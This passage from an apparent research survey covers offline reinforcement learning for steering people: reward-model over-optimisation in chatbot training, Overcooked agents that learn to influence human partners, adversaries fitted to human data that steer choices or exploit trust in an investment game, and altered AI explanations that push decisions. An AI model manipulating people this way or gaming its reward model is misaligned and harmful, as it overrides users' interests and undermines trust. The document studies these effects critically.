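Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an action outside the log. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit a separate value $V(s)$ for each state and put it in place of the maximum:

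$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the first loss counts an action that turns out better than $V(s)$ nine times as much as one that turns out worse. Suppose the log contains two messages equally often in some state, with Q-values of 0.10 and 0.20. At $\tau = 0.5$ the fitted value is their average, 0.15. It rises to 0.17 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.19 at $\tau = 0.9$, and approaches 0.20 as $\tau$ approaches 1. It cannot exceed 0.20 because the calculation includes no untried messages. The final policy imitates the log, giving more weight to actions whose Q-value exceeds $V(s)$.

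IQL keeps its two losses separate to reduce the effect of luck. A learner may practise after a poor message because she happened to have a free evening, and a lopsided loss on the outcomes themselves would overvalue the message because of that luck. IQL applies the lopsided loss only to the comparison between actions, and averages over chance events in the ordinary way. Luck can still distort the estimates. If the app sent a message only three times and all three learners practised, the message's Q-value will probably be too high, and a high $\tau$ will favour it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a compromise between using the best actions in the log and being misled by noise.

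All three methods can do better than any single record because they can join the good parts of different records. For example, one employee may have been good at winning learners back after a lapse, and another at keeping them going afterwards. Hong and colleagues used this kind of recombination when they trained a system to influence its human partners in a cooking game.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

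Pessimistic training can keep a simulated robot upright even when the rewards are wrong, an effect the designers of pessimistic methods did not expect. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in logs of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with their signs reversed, then trained policies on the altered logs using pessimistic methods. In one log of a hopping robot, the robot had stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. After training with a pessimistic method called ATAC, it stayed up for 808 steps with the true reward and nearly 1,000 with each of the three wrong rewards.

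The explanation is that each episode stopped when the robot fell, and the researchers had removed the moment of falling from the altered logs. A policy trained to stay in familiar situations must therefore avoid falling, whatever its reward. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". It produces good behaviour when most ways of staying in the logged situations are good.

The effect disappears without that condition. In a running task where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation in most cases. The effect also depends on the method. On a walking log, CQL scored 81 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. The researchers also chose the degree of pessimism for each log based on the policies' actual performance, so the true reward had some influence even on policies that never trained on it.

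A policy trained offline may do well on a benchmark because of the data in its log, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that the reward was right. Li and colleagues suggest training with deliberately wrong rewards as a check. A company could do the same with a system that steers people. If a reminder policy trained on random rewards sends much the same messages as one trained on the real rewards, the policy's behaviour comes mostly from the log.

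The records a designer leaves out may matter as much as the reward. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the logs of a safety benchmark and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's safety limit on nine of 16 tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each task. By analogy, designers who don't want an app to shame people could delete shaming messages from the logs before training, and pessimism would make the policy less likely to send them.

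The same tendency can work against users. If a company's records stop when somebody deletes the app, a policy that tends to stay within the data may favour whatever keeps people from leaving, even when the reward does not include retention. Li and colleagues warn that policies can also learn social biases from a log, and that changing the reward labels will not easily remove them. Their experiments used only simulated robots, so the strength of these effects with people has yet to be measured.

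### What pessimism costs

A policy held to the log cannot find anything much better than the log allows. Under CQL, training amounts to maximising the estimated reward minus a penalty, which in each state is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

For a policy that copies the log, the sum is zero. If the app sent message B with a propensity of 0.2, the sum is 0.56 for a policy that chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss, and 4 for one that always sends B. With a propensity of 0.01, the sum for always sending B would be 99. For a given policy, the sum depends only on how often the old system sent each message, so an excellent message that the old system rarely sent gets the same penalty as an equally rare terrible one.

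*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the effect on two simulated robots. CQL performed worse as the share of random behaviour rose in a log that mixed random and expert records. More random records make the logging policy less like the expert, so CQL penalises expert-like actions more heavily.

Less pessimism brings back the overestimates, and the log alone is not enough to determine the right amount. The larger problem is that a pessimistic policy produces no data that could show it is too cautious. Even if an untried message would have got 20%, the policy will not send it, so the next log will not contain it and the next policy will avoid it too. Only deliberate experiments, such as LinkedIn's partly randomised notifications, supply the missing data.

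Pessimism also doesn't protect against steering that the log already contains. If guilt-inducing messages were common in the log and brought people back, BCQ, CQL and IQL will all recommend them.

### When people change in response

Even for actions that the log contains, people's logged responses may not predict how they will respond under a new policy, because people get used to messages, notice patterns and adjust. The discussion so far has assumed that responses stay the same, as they do for a robot, whose joints work the same way under a new policy as under the old one.

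Suppose the response rate to message B is 24% minus one percentage point for every 5% of evenings on which a learner gets it, while message A always gets 10%. The old system sent B on 20% of evenings, so B got a 20% response. Weighting the log therefore gives an estimate of 20% for "always send B", even though the propensities are exact and the log has plenty of records of B. When the app sends B every evening, the response falls to 4%. The best mixture sends B on 35% of evenings and gets 12.5% overall, barely more than the old system's 12%.

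Research on *performative prediction* deals with this gap between how people behave under the old model and under the new one. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) point out in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* that much of this literature assumes people's reactions have no memory and depend only on the model now in use. That assumption does not fit a learner who has had the same warning every night for a month.

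Adding each learner's recent messages to the state helps, because the designer can then model how responses weaken with repetition. But under the old policy hardly anyone received B on ten evenings in a row, so the designer still has to extrapolate to message histories that are rare in the log. Other changes may not appear in the log at all. For example, learners might work out that the "last chance" warning arrives whether or not their streak is in danger, but they can only do so after the app starts sending it every night.

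A log can also be too cautious about a new policy. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, but they themselves model the opposite case, in which people come to like what they are shown. A person's tastes and an item are both lists of numbers of length 1, $p$ and $q$, and the product $p^\top q$ measures how much the person likes the item. After each recommendation the tastes move to

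$$p + \eta\,(p^\top q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, someone who starts with a liking of 0.2 for an item reaches 0.96 after 30 recommendations of it. A log from a system that varied its recommendations would greatly underrate this policy. The model is theoretical and its step size $\eta$ is not a measurement, but it shows that a log can mislead in either direction.

Pessimism does not help here, because it penalises actions that are rare in the log, and message B was common. The practical precautions are to introduce a new policy gradually, keep a randomised group for comparison, and rely less on old records the longer the new policy has run.

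### Over-optimised reward models

Chatbot training also selects overestimates. Many developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a *reward model* that predicts those choices, and train the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model's data cover only some kinds of answer. Under strong training, the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and its score keeps rising after people would have stopped preferring its answers. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

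Experiments usually replace human raters with a large "gold" model, because using people would take an enormous number of ratings, and fit smaller reward models to the gold model's choices. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the best-known result, by Gao and colleagues. As training moves a chatbot away from its starting point, the gold model's score first rises with the square root of the distance, then stalls or falls. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have changed.

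Aouad and colleagues asked how far training can usefully go with a given amount of feedback. They model the problem as choosing among answers whose true quality varies at random with standard deviation $\sigma$, much like choosing among the ten messages, except that these answers really do differ. With $M$ comparisons and a distance limit of $K$, they prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

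where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the data cannot support any more improvement, and further training risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Because of the logarithm, extra feedback adds little gain. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model (a simulated judge) of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But simulated people can differ a good deal from real ones, so the shape of the curve is better established than the point at which real users would become dissatisfied.

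Larger reward models help with over-optimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that over-optimisation changes smoothly with the size of the reward model and depends only weakly on the size of the chatbot, although the evidence on chatbot size covers just two sizes. Methods that skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices show the same over-optimisation, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

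Pessimistic scoring and combining several reward models can each reduce the damage. Another approach is to collect new judgements on the chatbot's current answers and refit the reward model, which supplies the correction that a fixed log lacks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated refitting slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

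## Can a system learn to influence people in ways that nobody in the data tried?

Pessimistic training keeps a policy close to the logged data, but only one action at a time. The policy can still combine familiar actions into a sequence that appears nowhere in the data, and that sequence may influence people in a way that nobody in the data tried. Hong and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

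The players put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, which earns 20 points. At each step a player can stand still, move one square, or interact with whatever is in front of them. They can't send messages, so one player can influence the other only by moving things around the kitchen or standing in the way.

### Stitching

Suppose that in one recorded game a player puts a plate on the counter near her partner, changes her mind and picks it up again. In another game, a plate is already lying near the partner. The other player walks off to fetch an onion, and the partner takes the plate, serves the soup and earns 20 points. If the partner's whole response counts as one step, Q-learning values walking off at 20 in that situation. Putting the plate down earns nothing by itself, but it leads to the same situation, so with a discount of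 0.9 its value is

$$Q(\text{holding a plate},\ \text{put it down}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.$$

No record contains both steps. Researchers call joining pieces from different records *stitching*. Imitation would miss the opportunity because it copies what the first player did, including picking the plate up again. Hong and colleagues used a discount of 0.99. A delivery ten steps away then keeps about 90% of its value, so credit can pass back along much longer chains.

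*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline reinforcement learning to scheduling, notes that useful fragments are far more common than complete examples. A log rarely contains any particular long sequence, but it may well contain each of the steps. For example, hardly any learner received message B ten evenings in a row.

Pessimism does little to prevent stitching. Hong and colleagues trained their policies with CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in a given state. If players in the log often put plates down and often walked away from plates, CQL does not penalise a policy that does one after the other.

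### The plate on the counter

The log for the first experiment came from 25 games of *Overcooked* between pairs of people. Each game lasted 1,200 steps. People usually work out a good strategy quickly, which leaves little for a machine partner to improve, so the researchers made teamwork worse in five of the games. They gave one player a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters and did not tell the other, who then had trouble predicting what their partner would do. The other 20 games followed the ordinary rules.

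The researchers tested the trained policies under the ordinary rules and under two new goals that nobody in the log had been pursuing. Soups counted double under one goal if the human partner delivered them, and under the other if they contained only tomatoes. The researchers needed no new games for training because they could recalculate the rewards in the old records to match a different goal.

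Ten people then played with the policies, for a total of 30 games with each method in each of two kitchen layouts. Each game lasted 400 steps. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, the players did not know about the double points. The policy could therefore collect the delivery bonus only if its partner decided to deliver the soup for some other reason.

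Hong and colleagues compared offline reinforcement learning with three alternatives: imitating all the recorded games, imitating only the ten with the highest rewards, and fictitious co-play, which used no human records and trained in a simulator with a population of artificial partners. The offline method scored highest on every task. According to Science News Explores, teams using offline reinforcement learning averaged about 220 points when human deliveries counted double, around 50% more than the next best method. With the tomato bonus, they averaged about 165 points, roughly twice what the other teams scored.

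These scores alone don't establish that the policy influenced anyone. Plain imitation doesn't use rewards, so it could not adjust to a new goal. Fictitious co-play may have struggled because its agents ended up in unfamiliar situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in *OvercookedV2* by pairing agents that had trained separately. In a layout called Forced Coordination, which Hong and colleagues also used, agents scored 199 with the partner they had trained with and 138 with strangers. When the agents trained from a wider range of starting situations, the score with strangers rose to 193, which suggests that most of the trouble had come from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing strategies. Gessler and colleagues also saw agents get stuck when a human player left plates on several counters. Training on human games exposes a policy to this sort of clutter,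 which could give it an advantage over simulator-trained agents even if it never influences its partner.

Hong and colleagues also found that teams with their policy earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and took this as a sign that coordination was improving. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, since no team can score until the first soup is ready.

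The better evidence is the policy's behavior in one game with the delivery bonus. The policy put a plate on the counter near its human partner and left to collect ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who was carrying an onion, dropped it, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the log and found no case of anyone doing this, though they did find the components of the behavior, such as players who picked up a plate by mistake and then left it on a counter.

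The invention is modest. Both layouts allow players to pass each other ingredients, and the bonus in five games had encouraged some players to leave ingredients on counters. But nobody in the log had used a plate to get a partner to serve, and the policy was given no information that this would work.

### Inferring the partner's strategy

The plate changes what the partner does next, but not necessarily the partner's overall strategy, which Hong and colleagues' second method is meant to influence. Suppose tomato soups count double and the partner keeps fetching onions. An agent can stand in front of the onions, but it should stop blocking and get on with its own work once the partner has switched to tomatoes. It therefore needs to know what the partner is trying to do, which may not be clear from a single snapshot of the kitchen.

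The method represents the partner's hidden strategy as a list of eight numbers, $z$. An *encoder* $f$ estimates $z$ from the recent history $h$, here the last four states, and a *decoder* $d$ uses $z$ to predict what happens next. Training adjusts both to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big].$$

The first term favours estimates of $z$ that help to predict the next state $s'$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the encoder for moving its estimate far from $p_0$, the estimate from one step earlier. The estimate should therefore change only when the partner's behaviour warrants it. Nobody has to label the strategies. If partners seeking onions move differently from partners seeking tomatoes, the encoder can improve its predictions by telling them apart.

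In *Overcooked*, the partner's strategy affects little of the next state apart from the partner's position, so in practice the decoder predicted only the partner's next action. Hong and colleagues then trained a policy with CQL as before, adding $z$ as an input. The Q-value became $Q(s,a,z)$, so the value of a move could depend on the kind of partner.

For this experiment, the researchers collected 20 new games in each of two layouts where players could block each other. One player in each pair knew that tomato soups counted double and that the partner didn't know this. That player had a reason to try to influence the partner, and the researchers wanted them to. The log may therefore contain the tactics that the policy later used, so the claim that a system can find new ways to influence people depends on the first experiment.

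Of the methods tested with the same ten people, the policy with the encoder did best. It scored roughly 50% more than offline reinforcement learning without the encoder, according to Science News Explores. Another version received the same history as a direct input, with no separate training to infer a strategy. It did better than a policy that saw only the current state, but worse than the one with the encoder. An offline adaptation of LILI, an earlier method designed for partners whose strategy stays fixed throughout a game, also did worse than the policy with the encoder.

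As a control, Hong and colleagues replaced the human with a scripted partner that always picked up onions and could not be influenced. All the methods then scored about the same, so the new policy's advantage with people did not come simply from cooking better. But it might have come partly from predicting where the partner was going, which would help the policy keep out of the way and time its own moves. A partner that always does the same thing gives the policy little chance to use that skill. In one recorded game, the agent did influence its partner by blocking the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes, and then went back to its own tasks. Counting how often people switched ingredients after being blocked would show how much of the gain came from influence.

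The paper calls this "long-term" influence, but each game lasted 400 steps. People who keep meeting the same agent may learn to work around it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) used repeated interactions with simulated people to test a method that infers hidden strategies. In a driving task, the method failed to keep the simulated driver out of the robot's lane and had more collisions than that paper's own approach. Real people may adapt differently from the simulated ones.

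### When records of different people can be joined

The value of 18 for putting down the plate depends on the assumption that a partner who finds a plate left by the agent will respond as the partner did in the other recorded game. But that partner may have put the plate there herself because she was about to serve the soup. If so, her plan explains what she did, and a plate left by someone else may not prompt the same response.

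Suppose that players who plan to serve take a nearby plate 90% of the time, and other players take it 10% of the time. In the log, 80% of the players with a plate nearby were planning to serve, so players took a nearby plate 74% of the time. The agent puts plates near all its partners, of whom only 30% are planning to serve, so they take the plate 34% of the time. Q-learning would value putting a plate nearby at 13.3 points, when it is worth 6.1.

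In general, the response in the log is an average over the partners' hidden strategies:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_z P(s' \mid s, a, z)\,P(z \mid s, a).$$

Stitching is safe if $z$ makes no further difference once the recorded state is known, or if the mix of strategies, $P(z \mid s,a)$, is the same under the new policy as it was in the log. Hong and colleagues described each state by 64 hand-chosen features, which included the distances to the other player and to the nearest plate, ingredient and pot, but not the other player's intentions.

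Recording more detail reduces this problem but makes stitching harder. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant walking on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which almost never does. Similarly, the more a log records about each situation, the less often two records pass through the same situation. A short description makes many games look alike, which gives the algorithm many places to join them, but it leaves out more of the reasons for what people did. Adding an estimate of $z$ helps, though four past states can't reveal a plan that the partner has not yet begun to carry out.

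In *Overcooked*, the assumption held well enough for the plate to work on a real person. It is more doubtful in the reminder app. Some records might show new learners practising after a guilt-inducing message, and others might show daily learners buying a subscription. Stitching these records together produces a route from guilt to subscription that no learner has taken. But if the daily learners practised because they were moving to Spain, and the app never recorded that, learners who practise out of guilt may never subscribe.

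Learning from logs is also harder when partners adjust to each other. *CODA* (2026) trained two artificial players offline on simple games, using logs that covered the whole range of actions. A standard method still settled on poor joint behaviour, because the log was fixed while both players' policies were changing. *CODA* improves on this by generating artificial records that match the players' current policies. Doing the same for human partners would require a good user model.

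### Recombination and extrapolation

Stitching can produce a new strategy without extrapolation, as long as the log covers every situation along the way. If nobody in the log had put down a plate, the policy could not have learned what effect a plate on the counter has. Likewise, a reminder app could learn a new order for its existing messages, but not the effect of a message it had never sent.

A policy that tries to combine familiar steps can end up in unfamiliar situations. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained programs to move boxes from one quarter of a six-by-six grid to a neighbouring quarter, then tested them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two of the moves they had practised. A Q-learning program succeeded almost every time with one box and never with four. With several boxes, it sometimes moved one to the final quarter while others were still in the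 starting quarter, an arrangement that had not appeared in training.

In another version of the task, every arrangement that could arise was already familiar from training. The programs had practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the methods did nearly as well as in training, including some without the step-by-step updates that produced the value of 18 above. Larger neural networks narrowed the remaining gap. The experiments involved no people. The programs also collected their own data, so the harder version would probably be even more difficult with a fixed log.

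Passing a plate resembles the task with one box because it has two steps, and players in the log had often been in the situation between them. A month of reminders has many more steps, any of which could lead to a situation the log doesn't cover. The *Overcooked* result is therefore good evidence that offline learning can find short new tactics, but much weaker evidence that it can plan a long campaign.

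### Later work with simulated partners

Much of the later research on machine teammates has used simulated partners instead of human records. Rohan Paleja, a computer scientist who was not involved in the *Overcooked* study, told Science News Explores that its approach was "applicable to a lot of real-world problems". Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, nevertheless train without human data, which they consider too expensive to collect for every task and team size. They first create a pool of artificial teams, with a reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second network then estimates the probability $p_t(m)$ that the current game resembles the play of team $m$, whose past performance gives it a score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1. The quality of the game so far is

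$$Q(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m),$$

and the agent earns a bonus whenever this rises over the next few steps. For example, suppose there are two teams with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the probability that the game resembles the better team goes from 20% to 60%, quality rises from 0.42 to 0.66 and the bonus is 0.24.

Hong and colleagues' policy influenced people because this happened to raise its score, whereas Sheng and Paleja reward steering directly. Their method outperformed the alternatives in a study with 30 participants, where each team had two people and one machine. They also tried rewarding agents just for handing objects to each other, but some agents then passed things back and forth without getting any more cooking done.

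Other systems steer people to learn about them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a kitchen robot that tries to identify early which meal its partner is making. Pancakes and muffins both begin with batter, so watching someone mix it reveals little about which one they are making. The robot plans its own actions so that the person sooner reaches a step that differs between the recipes. It identified people's goals sooner and more accurately than the comparison methods. The designers gave the robot a list of possible goals and ways of pursuing them, so it had much less to learn about people than a system that learns from a log.

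Several projects infer a partner's strategy to adapt to it. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) both learn hidden strategies from recorded games between artificial players. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches a model of possible partners for those its agent does badly with, then trains the agent on them. The agent worked better with real people than five earlier methods did. These results concern adaptation, so they aren't evidence for or against the finding about influence. Hong and colleagues suggested dialogue as a more realistic test, and *Planning without Search* (2025) applies offline reinforcement learning to language models.

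### The choice of goal

The people in Hong and colleagues' tests benefited from being influenced, in that their teams scored more points, but the training method doesn't guarantee such a benefit. The researchers gave the policy a new goal by recalculating the rewards in records they already had, and a company could do the same with a goal that its users would reject.

Hong and colleagues raise this danger themselves and call influence "a double-edged sword". An agent that knows something its partner doesn't can act as a coach, but if it has the wrong objective or a mistaken picture of the world, the same skill makes people do worse. Their example is recommender systems that waste people's time and polarise them. They say a crucial next step is to make agents properly uncertain about what people want.

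An AI can use objectionable means to reach an acceptable goal. Micah Carroll, lead author of the survey of manipulation discussed earlier, told Science News Explores that blocking someone's path may be fine in a game, but that it would be dangerous for an AI to block access to real places or information. A person might accept an AI that argues for a strategy but not one that forces it on them, and Carroll said that people still lack good ways to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept.

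Robotics researchers have built limits of this kind for physical safety. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let a simulated robot influence a person only when it has a backup action that would keep the person safe. This works because a collision is easy to define, but a safe backup is much harder to define when a system is influencing how people spend their evenings.

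## How well do steering policies learned from data work on real people?

Hong and colleagues tested their *Overcooked* policies on ten people, too few to tell how reliably learned steering works. Larger studies have used simpler tasks. In several, researchers fitted a user model to records of behaviour, trained a policy against the model, and then tested the policy on people. The difference between the policy's results with the model and with people measures how well the model stands in for them.

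### Steering choices between two squares

In an experiment in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiling face meant the chosen square had paid one cent. Before each choice, an algorithm called the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its objective was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not put all the rewards on the target.

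Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many sessions. The researchers instead used records of 484 people who had already done the task with no adversary involved. They fitted a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events forward from one step to the next. With $x_t$ for the summary, $a$ for choices and $r$ for rewards, the network computes

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad P(a_t = a \mid x_t) = \pi_t(a).$$

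Fitting adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices people made. The researchers then froze this user model and trained the adversary against it with a version of Q-learning. The adversary's state included the trial number, the rewards it had already used, and $x_t$. It had four actions (reward both squares, neither, or either one alone), and it earned a point whenever the model chose the target.

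In the final test, 157 new people made the choices, and the network only tracked each person's history so that the adversary could respond to it. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% when the adversary was run against the user model.

In simulated sessions, the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once a person was likely to keep choosing the target, it placed rewards on the other square, where the person would probably miss them. Someone with a 10% chance of choosing the other square will miss nine in ten of the rewards placed there. After the opening run, the adversary rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed people's choices. When a person chose the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing, and went straight back to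 the target. With them, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each failed try.

Relative to an even split, the user model predicted an effect of 26.4 percentage points, but the effect on people was 20 points, about three-quarters as large. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the data. The optimiser's curse may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers trained adversaries with 18 different settings, evaluated each at nine stages of training, and kept the one that did best against the user model. They averaged 2,000 simulated sessions for each evaluation, so luck played little part, but averaging does not remove errors in the user model.

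A test on artificial learners suggests that the method loses little effectiveness when the user model is accurate. The researchers repeated the procedure with data from 1,000 copies of a simple Q-learning program. The resulting adversary reached 73.8% against the network fitted to those data and 73.4% against the program itself, so most of the loss with people probably came from the difficulty of modelling them.

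The researchers also swapped the two adversaries in simulation. The one trained for people reached only 55.2% against Q-learning programs, and the one trained for Q-learning programs reached 58.1% against the model of people. An adversary's success thus depends heavily on how the learners it trained against behave.

### Mistakes and trust

The same procedure worked in two other tasks. In one, people had to press the space bar when a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The rare shape appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only which trials those were, and it received no information about how the person was doing. The user model was learned from data on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, and 139 others faced the adversary's order. They made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 under random order.

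People in the data made more mistakes on the rare shape as the session went on, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It could not put them all there, because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more mistakes. If the adversary pushed some people over that limit, the analysis excluded the people most affected and so understated the effect.

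The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and gives any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns some share of the tripled amount. To collect data, the researchers had 232 people play the investor with a trustee that returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% at random. They fitted a user model to these games and trained two trustees against it, one to earn as much as possible and one to make the two players' totals equal.

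The selfish trustee returned a lot in the early rounds, sharply reduced its repayments once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. It played with 209 people and earned significantly more than the random trustee. The fair trustee also built trust early, but then returned amounts roughly in proportion to what people invested. It played with 155 people and produced a smaller gap in earnings than either of the other two trustees. The selfish and fair trustees both did slightly worse with people than in simulation. The researchers could use their model of how people respond to repayments as easily for a cooperative goal as for an exploitative one.

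Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the method works only if extrapolation error, which they call "covariate shift" and which also affects offline reinforcement learning, is not too severe. This error can arise in the investment game because random repayments cover every possible response to a single round, but ten rounds allow almost ten million sequences of repayments. The 232 games therefore contain hardly any in which a trustee steadily builds trust and then exploits it.

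As a precaution, the researchers kept the networks small, with no more than ten units, which limits how erratic the predictions can be. They also propose repeatedly testing the adversary on people, adding the new records to the data, refitting the user model and training again. They conjecture that this would often converge on the desired behaviour.

### Intuition against models

The game with two squares comes from the Choice Engineering Competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition as a test of whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants in the static track fixed all the rewards in advance, choosing from about $6 \times 10^{46}$ possible arrangements. Entrants in the dynamic track submitted a program that could respond to each person's choices.

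The announcement included simulations of how much the choice of model matters, with a Q-learning program as the player. An intuitive schedule, with the target's rewards at the start and the other square's at the end, led it to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for that player raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one to 70%. When the designer instead optimised the schedules for CATIE, a different model of choice, the results were 53% and 52%, lower than with the intuitive schedule, which used no model.

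The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the best performer, a program that its designers wrote by hand. Two nearly identical versions of it got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time on average. The idea came from informal trials on colleagues. In *Behind RaCaS*, the team recalls that people kept saying "I think I've figured out the logic", and that it began to suspect that finding a pattern was rewarding in itself.

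Their program, RaCaS, therefore gives the target a pattern that people can follow. At first every second click on the target earns a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth, and towards the end the intervals shorten again. If a person tries the other square, the pattern pauses until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places rewards on the other square when the person is about to collect one from the target, and leaves that square's remaining rewards for the final trials. The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues learned a similar strategy, but without the regular pattern.

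This result seems to contradict the organisers' conclusion in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines tendencies such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

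The two conclusions are compatible if the organisers' conclusion applies only to the static track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that the organisers' 2023 preprint covers that track, and their own program was in the dynamic track. The confidence intervals they report put the best static schedule at about 65%.

| Policy | Type | Basis | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS | Dynamic | Psychological intuition | 69.8% |
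| Best static schedule | Static | CATIE model | about 65% |
| RaCaS team's best static schedule | Static | Psychological intuition | about 64% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues (tested separately) | Dynamic | Network fitted to 484 people | 70% |

Even within the static track, models had little advantage over the best intuitive design. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's 64% was not significantly different from the winner's score. CATIE may still have beaten the intuitive entries as a group, since some were presumably much worse.

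RaCaS may have beaten the CATIE schedule because a dynamic program can respond to what each person does, rather than because intuition works better than a model. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the ability to respond alone added six points when the underlying model was right. A dynamic program based on CATIE might have matched or beaten RaCaS. The closest existing comparison is the learned adversary, which scored practically the same as RaCaS in a separate study. Learning from data thus did about as well as a clever human designer, without anyone having to think of the tactics. However, a hand-made schedule that ignored people's choices was only about six points behind the adversary.

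Steering left people slightly worse off. Those who played against RaCaS collected about as many rewards as they would have by choosing at random, and fewer than people who faced most of the other entries. Among RaCaS players, those who divided their choices most evenly collected 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The others seldom found the rewards on the square they chose less, which made it look worse than it was and gave them a further reason to avoid it. Both squares had the same number of rewards, so an auditor who only counted them would have found no difference.

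### Changing the explanation

Steering can also work through the explanation that comes with a recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who make a yes-or-no decision with advice from an AI model. The explanation is a list of numbers showing how much each feature of the case counted for or against the model's recommendation. LIME and SHAP are two standard methods for producing such lists.

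In the study's four tasks, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. For each task, the researchers first recorded 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people. Some of these people saw explanations in which the researchers had randomly hidden or exaggerated some of the numbers, so the log included reactions to unusual explanations as well as ordinary ones.

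A small neural network $H$ then learned to predict a person's decision from the case $x$, the AI's recommendation $y$ (1 or −1) and the explanation $e$. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. To steer someone towards a chosen decision $\hat y$, the researchers searched for a new explanation $e'$ that made the network predict it:

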